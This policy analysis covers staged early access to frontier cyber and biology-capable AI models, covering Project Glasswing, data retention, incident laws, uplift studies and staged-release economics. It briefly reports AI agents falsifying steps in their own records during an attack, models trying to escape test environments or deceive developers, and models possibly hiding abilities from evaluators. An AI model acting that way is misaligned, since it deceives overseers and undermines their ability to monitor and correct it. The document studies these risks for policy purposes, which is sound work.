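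When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it warned that access to permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially for customers who use its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less of who they are and what they are doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* interpreted this to mean that users in the highest tier might have to give up zero retention. It warned that a security team's prompts show which systems the team is examining and which flaws it has found, so anyone who stole OpenAI's logs would learn about unrepaired weaknesses in many organisations at once.

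Under a general rule introduced in June, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. By default, none of its staff can read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Many customers objected, particularly those in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Both developers responded with systems that monitor use over time but let the customer control the records.

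| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who examines flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for Mythos and Fable | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI but locked with the customer's keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the problem |

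OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero retention, and organisations that use zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber must set up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero retention for Fable until its new system is ready. But its *Covered Models* lists no such offer for Mythos, the stronger, restricted model, so the stricter rule still applies to it.

These systems are a clear improvement for a bank, but they are less certain to help bystanders. The bank's security team knows which tests it has authorised, so it can dismiss a false alarm faster than an outsider could. But if the team is misusing the model, or the bank would rather hide an embarrassing incident, the alert goes to people with a reason to ignore it. OpenAI still learns that something serious has happened and can end the account's access.

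Thirty days is also a short time to keep records. If the January incident that Anthropic discovered in August had involved a participant, and no automated system had flagged the activity, the records would have been deleted months before the discovery. Keeping them for a year would give investigators a much better chance of finding out what happened, and the bank could hold the records itself.

### What Glasswing partners could tell outsiders

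Glasswing's partners themselves asked for the terms that at first kept their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, they worried that sensitive findings would be exposed and that attackers would target them if their membership became known.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, argued in a May 2026 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He and other critics worried that smaller organisations could be running the same faulty software without knowing it.

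Anthropic began sending partners new terms the week before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted the change, though other critics were already pressing the company. Partners may now reveal that they belong to Glasswing and share findings, tools, advice and code with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers, journalists and the public.

Some of what participants have shared is useful without exposing a specific flaw. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* describes a post by the security chief of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. Security teams tend to leave minor bugs unfixed for a long time, so this finding gives even teams without Mythos a reason to revisit them.

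The new terms allow partners to warn others but do not require it, so a bank that finds a flaw in widely used software can still keep it to itself. Quartz reports that banks with access have passed findings on to community and regional banks without it, but a small bank should not have to depend on a larger competitor's goodwill. In a drug trial, the sponsor has to warn every doctor who is testing the drug. A comparable rule for Glasswing would require Anthropic to tell every partner when the model has done something dangerous while one of them was using it.

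### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Partners who share a finding must still follow responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure. The finder gives the software's maintainer time to fix the flaw before publishing the details, usually up to 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, made this limit well known. If the maintainer releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer gets only seven days to fix it.

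The deadline is a compromise. If finders published at once, attackers could use the flaw before anyone repaired it. If they waited indefinitely, a slow maintainer would have little reason to hurry, and users would never learn they were exposed.

AI makes the compromise harder. A volunteer who maintains a small project can probably handle one report in 90 days, but perhaps not 40 that arrive in the same week. Waiting longer is also risky, because somebody else's model may find the same flaws. The repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* cites a Gartner warning that the time between a repair and the first attack has collapsed. The 30 days after a repair may therefore be more dangerous than they used to be.

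This limits what Gottheimer's principle can achieve. A large bank can warn a small one to disconnect a certain program or watch it closely, but it should not explain how to break in. Even without those details, an eavesdropper can learn from the warning which program to examine for weaknesses.

### Incident laws in California and New York

Disclosure practice deals with flaws in software, not with harm that an AI model has done. For that, two American states have set deadlines:

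- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large frontier developers 72 hours.

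New York's general deadline is much shorter than California's, and both are in the same range as the FDA's. The definitions of an incident differ far more. One unexpected hospital admission can trigger a drug report. California's definition covers four situations. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

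The Discord group's two weeks with Mythos Preview would probably not have qualified, because the group used the model without obtaining its weights and nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear. It injured no one, but some agents falsified steps in their own records, and lawyers could argue about whether that was the relevant kind of deception.

Neither law requires participants to report anything, because both apply to companies that develop frontier models, and a bank that merely uses one is not a developer. California does let members of the public send in reports, so a participant or a victim could volunteer one. Otherwise the state depends on the developer, which has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the participant keeps quiet and holds the only logs, the developer may never discover it. The participant's contractual duty to notify the developer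 is therefore essential.

### What is still missing

AI companies have no shared definition of an adverse event. One might count every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, while another counts only successful ones. The second company would look safer even if its models behaved worse. Medicine avoids some of this problem by recording events broadly and judging the cause afterwards. An equivalent definition for AI could cover any unauthorised access, damage or deception while a participant is using the model, whether the user, the model or a thief seems responsible.

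A count of such events also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks the model carried out. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might not be in a hundred million. Participants rarely know the total across the programme, but the developer can usually calculate it, even under zero retention, because it has to count usage for billing.

Near misses, such as Mythos 5's failed attacks during AISI's test, can easily go unreported. Medicine is an imperfect guide, since the FDA does not treat a reaction as life-threatening merely because a more severe one might have killed the patient. But the FDA does require reports of dangerous results in animals, even before any person has been harmed. A participant whose model attacks an outsider in a simulation has similar evidence of danger, but OpenAI's addendum does not clearly require the participant to report it.

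The biggest gap may be the lack of independent access to logs. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was valuable, but it began only after the harm. In a drug trial, a data monitoring committee reviews results while the trial is running and can still recommend stopping it. A committee for a programme like Glasswing would need regular access to alerts and a sample of the logs, and the right to publish its recommendation if the developer rejected it. Drug trial committees do not normally have that right to publish. They can manage without it partly because the FDA regulates the trials and may demand the committees' records afterwards, whereas most AI programmes have no such regulator.

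### Trade secrets and other people's data

Developers and participants have good reasons to resist outside scrutiny. A log may reveal how a developer's monitoring works, which would help people evade it. If a participant is a bank, the log may also contain the bank's source code, its suppliers' code and its customers' account details.

In the drug system, reviewers can see information that is kept secret from the public. The FDA sees confidential test results that even a patient's doctor may not see. When a data monitoring committee meets, the sponsor can attend an open session about matters such as recruitment, but only the committee and its statistician see the comparison between the groups. California similarly exempts incident reports from public-records requests and plans to publish anonymised summaries.

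Trade secrets are therefore a weak reason to refuse an independent reviewer who can protect them. Confidentiality matters more here than it does for drugs, because a leaked trial result may cost a company money, but a leaked collection of unrepaired flaws could help criminals attack thousands of organisations. Reviewers should probably examine logs of these flaws on the participant's own systems and take no copies.

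The privacy of the bank's customers is a harder problem, because they agreed to neither the monitoring nor the review. The bank can avoid much of it by giving the model invented customer data, which is often enough for finding flaws in software. When the bank has to use real data, its reports can usually leave out customers' identities, because other participants mainly need to know which version of the model was involved, what permissions it had, what it did and how somebody noticed.

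## What can a small trusted group reveal about wider release?

Even if participants reported every incident, an early-access programme with no serious incidents would be limited evidence that wider release is safe. Such incidents may be too rare to show up in a small group, and the developer has kept out the people most likely to cause one.

### The rule of three

Suppose 10,000 people use a model for a year and nobody causes a serious incident. The true rate could still be above zero, because the group may have been lucky. If each user independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of a year without one is (1 − p)^10,000. Statisticians conventionally look for the largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more. For n users, the rule of three puts that p at about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

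For 10,000 users, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If the developer then released the model to a million similar users, the clean record would be consistent with as many as 300 incidents a year. There might also be none, since the rule gives only an upper limit.

This assumes that the developer notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 10,000), or 3.75 in 10,000, which allows 375 incidents among a million users. If it catches 10%, the limit is 30 in 10,000. Developers seldom know what share of incidents they catch, because they cannot count the ones they missed.

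Real programmes are often much smaller. A year without incidents among the 200 or so organisations in Project Glasswing would still be consistent with an incident rate as high as 1.5% per organisation. Anthropic could count the staff with access instead, which might raise n to several thousand, but the rule assumes that users are independent. Colleagues at one bank share a login system and security rules, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 strangers. A developer would need three million users without an incident to bring the limit down to one in a million, and a release of that size would hardly be restricted.

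### When one loss outweighs all the others

Incidents also vary in size, so the average cost in a small sample can be badly misleading. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 incidents cost $10,000 each and the remaining one costs $10 billion. The true average is about $10 million. If a programme has 100 incidents, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that all of them are small, and the developer would then estimate the average at $10,000, a thousandth of the true figure. If one incident were large, the estimate would be about $100 million, which is ten times too high, and any further large incidents would raise it more.

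The figures are invented, but attacks on software could easily follow this pattern. Most break-ins affect one organisation, while a flaw in a library such as wolfSSL can expose billions of devices. To judge how bad things could get, a developer should look at who runs the software its model can attack, as well as at the average loss so far.

### Why defenders cannot stand in for attackers

Adding more participants would make the estimates more precise, but the group would still not represent the public. A developer can use the rule of three to extrapolate to a million users only if those users are similar to the participants, and vetting deliberately selects participants who differ from the public.

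The expected harm from misuse is the product of four factors:

expected harm = number of users × share who intend harm × chance that an attacker succeeds × damage per success

Suppose that one in 100,000 vetted users intends harm, compared with one in 10,000 members of the public. A group of 10,000 vetted users would contain 0.1 attackers on average, and a million public users would contain 100. If each attacker has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of damage, expected harm is $10,000 in the vetted group and $10 million in public. Expected harm grows a thousandfold while the number of users grows a hundredfold. The early stage would probably not have revealed this increase, because the vetted group most likely contained no attackers.

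Early access is much better at measuring unintended harm. A model may delete the wrong file or attack the wrong company while working for an honest user, and the developer can count such events per task. These rates may still not hold for the public. Security teams ask for far more hacking than ordinary users do, often with relaxed safeguards, so their rates may overstate the danger of public use. But they also supervise the model more expertly, which could hide problems a careless user would run into.

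| What the developer needs to know | What a vetted group reveals | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary work | A good deal, if the public will use the model for similar tasks | Tests on a wider range of tasks |
| Honest requests refused | A good deal, since participants complain | Tests with harmless requests |
| Harmful actions nobody requested | The rate, if it is high enough to appear in a small group | Simulations; internal use |
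| Share of users who intend harm | Almost nothing | Attempts to misuse earlier public models |
| An attacker's chance of success | Something about experts, from authorised attacks; little about novices | Studies in which people attempt harmful tasks |
| Damage per success | Little | Past attacks; analysis of who depends on the target |

Participants can show a developer that its safeguards block too much legitimate work. However, they have little reason to try to bypass the safeguards, and those in the higher tiers use versions with fewer of them. A year of trouble-free use by defenders is therefore weak evidence that the public version will resist a determined criminal.

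### How uplift studies work

Researchers can study an attacker's chance of success without waiting for attackers. They recruit ordinary people and ask all of them to attempt a task that resembles part of an attack, much as a challenge trial exposes every volunteer. The model's uplift is the difference it makes to their success.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model on its own, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people add anything beyond passing on its answers. Uplift is the success rate of people with the model divided by the rate of people without it. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the uplift is 2. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat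 as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

Researchers normally assign people to the groups at random so that differences in talent even out. The tasks are still only proxies for a real attack.

Missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small study will often fail to detect a large effect. To support a claim of safety, researchers should show that any effect lies below a limit they chose in advance.

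### Biology on a screen and in the laboratory

The most realistic published study of novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without instruction from staff.

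Only 4 of 77 people with the models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The models seemed more useful for parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

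The range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success, so the study is less reassuring than its headline result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that, they calculated, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

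The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems in virology and related fields, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the novices probably weren't getting the best performance out of them.

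This study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. But those flaws seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That would fit both results, since a novice can copy a model's answer but still has to learn to keep cells alive.

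Planning an attack lies somewhere between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon, before releasing one of its models, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked without the model, some had it from the start, and others wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions.

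Only radiological plans met that test. Amazon then trained the model against the problem and updated its content filters, and the model was below the thresholds when Amazon repeated the tests. This is a good example of a study changing a release. However, the test was strict because it included a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers examine many measures at once. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks. Researchers also cannot check the experts' scores against real outcomes, because nobody is allowed to carry out the plans.

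### Trained biologists and the choice of baseline

Experts may be more dangerous users than novices. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Experts checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would make it fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol.

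By June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 still fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Bigger trials with experts would be valuable, but METR (2026) expects them to be considerably harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new.

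The answer also depends on what researchers compare a model with. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, instead compares the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Ten novices used each model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and one participant's result was far from the rest. Everyone in the analysis had a model, so the comparison cannot show what either model adds to an ordinary web search.

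A good argument for Reflection's baseline is that if attackers can already use Kimi K3, releasing an equally capable model may add little risk. But a developer that compares each model only with the one before can miss a large change over time. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20%, no single step would look alarming, but the chance would be about six times as high by the end (1.2^10).

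Uplift need not raise overall risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This makes sense if some of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are already skilled. But the forecast deserves caution because experts and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the original trial.

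### Cybersecurity results that aged in months

Cybersecurity researchers can use more realistic tasks, because participants can attack computers built for the purpose. AISI commissioned a trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone then attempted three attack chains, sequences of steps that make up a complete attack.

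Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the differences in the study were not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial measured the models' safeguards as well as their abilities. Hong and colleagues had switched the classifiers off. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could do, while testing with the classifiers off is more relevant to a stolen model or a criminal who gets past the safeguards.

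RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that largely overturned their practical meaning. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

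The human trial tested chatbots that gave advice, but by 2026 agents could carry out the work themselves. A novice's lack of skill matters much less when the novice only has to start the agent, so Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation to test the model alone would have been especially useful here. However, the challenges had no one defending the systems, so they overstate how easily a novice could break into a well-run company.

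The NeuroGrid hacking contest offers a larger sample. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

### Outside evaluators and the time they get

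Good uplift studies take longer than developers usually allow before a release. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, and that a team of four worked on the project for over a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers less of an obstacle than finding skilled people to run it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, of seven leading AI companies, with an uplift trial. Amazon and Reflection have since published uplift trials too.

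Independent organisations can test a model more quickly than they can run a human trial, and unlike most participants in early access, they try to make it do dangerous things. But they often have very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, while others get access only once the public does.

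What evaluators can see matters too. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its answers, and they receive minimal information about it. This may be enough for a minor update.
- At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. This suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
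- At the highest, they can examine the model fully and train it further. This suits a step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results.

Without deeper access, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model lacks an ability or merely declines to show it. Training the model further can sometimes settle the question. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Developers have some reason for caution, since an evaluator with a version that never refuses could misuse it or let it leak. Evaluators are in effect another small trusted group and need similar security.

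METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for models released in between. It accepts that a developer might discover a danger only after release, provided misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. A developer could tighten them on a hosted model but not on an open-weight one.

A restricted stage could give researchers the time they now lack. If only vetted organisations have a model for three months, an eight-week trial can finish before the public gets it, and the developer can decide beforehand which results would delay wider release. The trial should test both the version the public will receive and one without safeguards, to show how much the safeguards achieve. The developer should also start building stronger safeguards before the results arrive. METR estimates that recent classifiers for biological and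 other weapons took teams of engineers months to develop, so a developer that waited for the results might have no stronger safeguards ready when the trial ended.

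## Does a head start for defenders protect everyone else?

A restricted stage also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a comparable model. Security researchers use "differential access" to mean distributing a capability in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. Differential access lets a developer tell bystanders who never agreed to a release that the release makes them safer, which is the best answer the developer has.

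But that answer holds only if defenders fix enough flaws in the software that bystanders use before attackers catch up.

### A bank and an attacker search the same software

The economist Joshua Gans models this race mathematically in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, fewer flaws remain when the attacker starts searching.

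As an invented example, suppose the software has four flaws, and each side has a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw in a given week. If both start together, the attacker has a 19% chance of finding at least one in the first week (1 − 0.95^4). If the bank starts eight weeks earlier and repairs everything it finds at once, the attacker's chance in its first week falls to 13%. With a 26-week head start, it falls to 5%.

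*The Oracle's Gambit* argues that defenders need a head start, however good the two sides' models are. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. If both sides get the same AI model on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't help the defender either, because both sides stay where they were.

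### Why full liability can be too much

A head start achieves little if the bank doesn't use it to search for flaws, and a bank that pays for none of its customers' losses has a weak reason to search. Gans therefore asks how much of the harm from a break-in the bank should pay for, and finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when the bank has a head start. Economists, by contrast, often recommend making whoever can prevent a harm pay for all of it.

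If the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly, it hurries to use them first. The bank's extra spending then buys less safety than it would against an attacker who carried on as before.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a break-in does $100 million of harm. A bank liable for half of that spends $2 million on defence and has a 10% chance of a break-in. The total cost to society is $12 million, made up of $10 million of expected harm and $2 million of defence. Under full liability, the bank spends $5 million. If the attacker did not react, the chance of a break-in would fall to 5% and the total cost to $10 million. But if the attacker hurries and the chance falls only to 8%, the total cost is $13 million, which is $1 million more than under half liability. The bank may still be right to spend the money, because cutting back while the attacker is hurrying could cost it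 even more.

The attacker cannot hurry during the exclusive period because it does not yet have the model. Gans finds that a longer period therefore justifies liability at least as high as a shorter one does, and that full liability is best if the period is long enough. Liability and early access therefore complement each other.

Gans derives these policy results for a bank whose initial exposure is small enough. Real companies may not meet this condition, since most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their software within a month. Gans's model also requires someone to set the level of liability. *Who Pays?*, from the American think tank CSIS, urges the US government to clarify the law on liability for cybersecurity and AI. The OpenAI terms described earlier make participants pay if their staff misuse a model, but Gans is concerned with the failure to use it well enough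 to protect others. Developers could address that failure without waiting for new laws, by making continued access depend on how quickly participants repair the flaws they find.

### When to withhold, stage or release at once

A longer head start makes everyone else wait longer for a useful model. Gans looks for the best combination of length of exclusive period and level of liability, and the resulting policy can be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case for a shorter exclusive period, possibly with weaker liability. Immediate release makes most sense when people would lose a lot by waiting and early access would prevent little harm. Withholding makes most sense when even a well-prepared bank would suffer more from attacks than the public would gain from the model.

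Better AI models help both attackers and defenders search for software flaws faster. Gans finds that this makes staged release the best policy in more situations, but does not necessarily call for a longer exclusive period for defenders. For example, a bank that can search its code in a week has less need for a six-month head start.

Commey (2026) questions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* whether restricting a model delays the right people. A government agency or a criminal gang may be able to steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign substitute, while a small company's security team often cannot. In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers take just over a year on average to get a substitute for a restricted model, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. If the developer released the model immediately, the attackers' chance of having the capability a year later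 would rise by 39 percentage points, and the defenders' by 50.

This does not show that immediate release is better. Commey considers opportunistic attackers too, who have almost no other way to get such a model and would gain nearly the full capability from a release. The acquisition times are assumptions too, and each of the four policies Commey compares is best under some of them. Commey also penalises the two open-weight policies for being irreversible.

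### What Glasswing's partners found

Project Glasswing is the largest real test of the argument so far. Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May 2026. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anyone who installs that version benefits from the fixes, even if they have never heard of Glasswing.

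Outsiders could not check most of these results. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic said it withheld the data because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would endanger users.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement required Mythos. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation is a reason to keep the model from attackers, but if a public model can find many of the same flaws, defenders lose less by not having Mythos.

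*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides better evidence on what the partners achieved. It compares 13 large Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from the programme, by counting the flaws each firm disclosed publicly in the six months before and after the April launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more. The number of flaws that the average Glasswing firm found itself and published rose from about four a month to 32.

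The size of the effect is uncertain. When Mosk compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms and ended the comparison in May, before any of those firms could have joined Glasswing, the increase was only about 40% and the statistical evidence was weak. Glasswing partners also received free usage credits and a lot of attention from their own management, so some of the increase may have come from searching harder. But Mosk found no similar change around the same date a year earlier, and the results strongly suggest that Mythos contributed to the increase.

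### Have attacks become less common?

Disclosing more flaws could help attackers as well as defenders, but Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure appears to have fallen, mainly because the firms disclosed more flaws; the number exploited did not measurably change.

Bystanders are better off only if that number falls. Mosk suggests that a fall may take longer, since most of the zero-days used between April and September were probably developed before the programme began. Zero-day exploitation is also so rare that the data could reveal a doubling but might miss a moderate rise or fall. So far, the evidence shows that partners removed flaws attackers could have found later, but not that they prevented attacks.

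### Found but not repaired

Many of the flaws the partners found were still secret, and probably unrepaired, when Anthropic reported its first results. Partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Outsiders can't easily count repairs in the partners' own software, but Anthropic publishes figures for the open-source projects it scans itself.

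| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Valid, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

Some maintainers asked to receive reports directly, so the reported flaws include some that nobody had assessed. Even so, maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them.

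Before a maintainer can repair a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a repair already exists and write a usable report. The maintainer then has to design a repair that does not break anything else. Anthropic said this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also said the number was low because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days and some repairs happen without a public notice.

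Later figures suggest that the 90-day explanation was too optimistic. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026). The share known to be repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws with no known repair tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known repair more than five months later.

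A harsher assessment by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), contrasts just 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. This comparison is misleading because the larger figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, also concluded that part of the criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and noted that they exclude the partners' unpublicised repairs to their own products. VulnCheck's complaint about maintainers' workload is more convincing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to read all 34 published reports and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

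Finding a flaw can add to the danger it already poses, because thieves can steal lists of known flaws and attackers can work backwards from a repair, as described earlier. Open-source projects are especially exposed, because anyone can read a change to the code before most users have installed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, so keeping the details secret for a while is much less useful.

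Slowing the search would reduce the backlog but leave more flaws for attackers to find with their own models. Speeding up repairs would be better, and AI can help with that too. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security product repaired over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a public model, though they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. Speed also has risks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested repairs written by AI agents and found failures that the first checks had missed.

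Large companies seem to be coping better than volunteers. Mosk found that Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by outside researchers as quickly as before, even though they had many more of their own to fix. A developer planning the next early-access programme may therefore help bystanders more by paying people to repair open-source software than by admitting another large company.

### How long does the head start last?

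Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days later. Partners' head starts varied. Some launch partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and Mosk found that disclosures by Glasswing firms had nearly doubled in March. The roughly 150 organisations admitted on 2 June had only a week.

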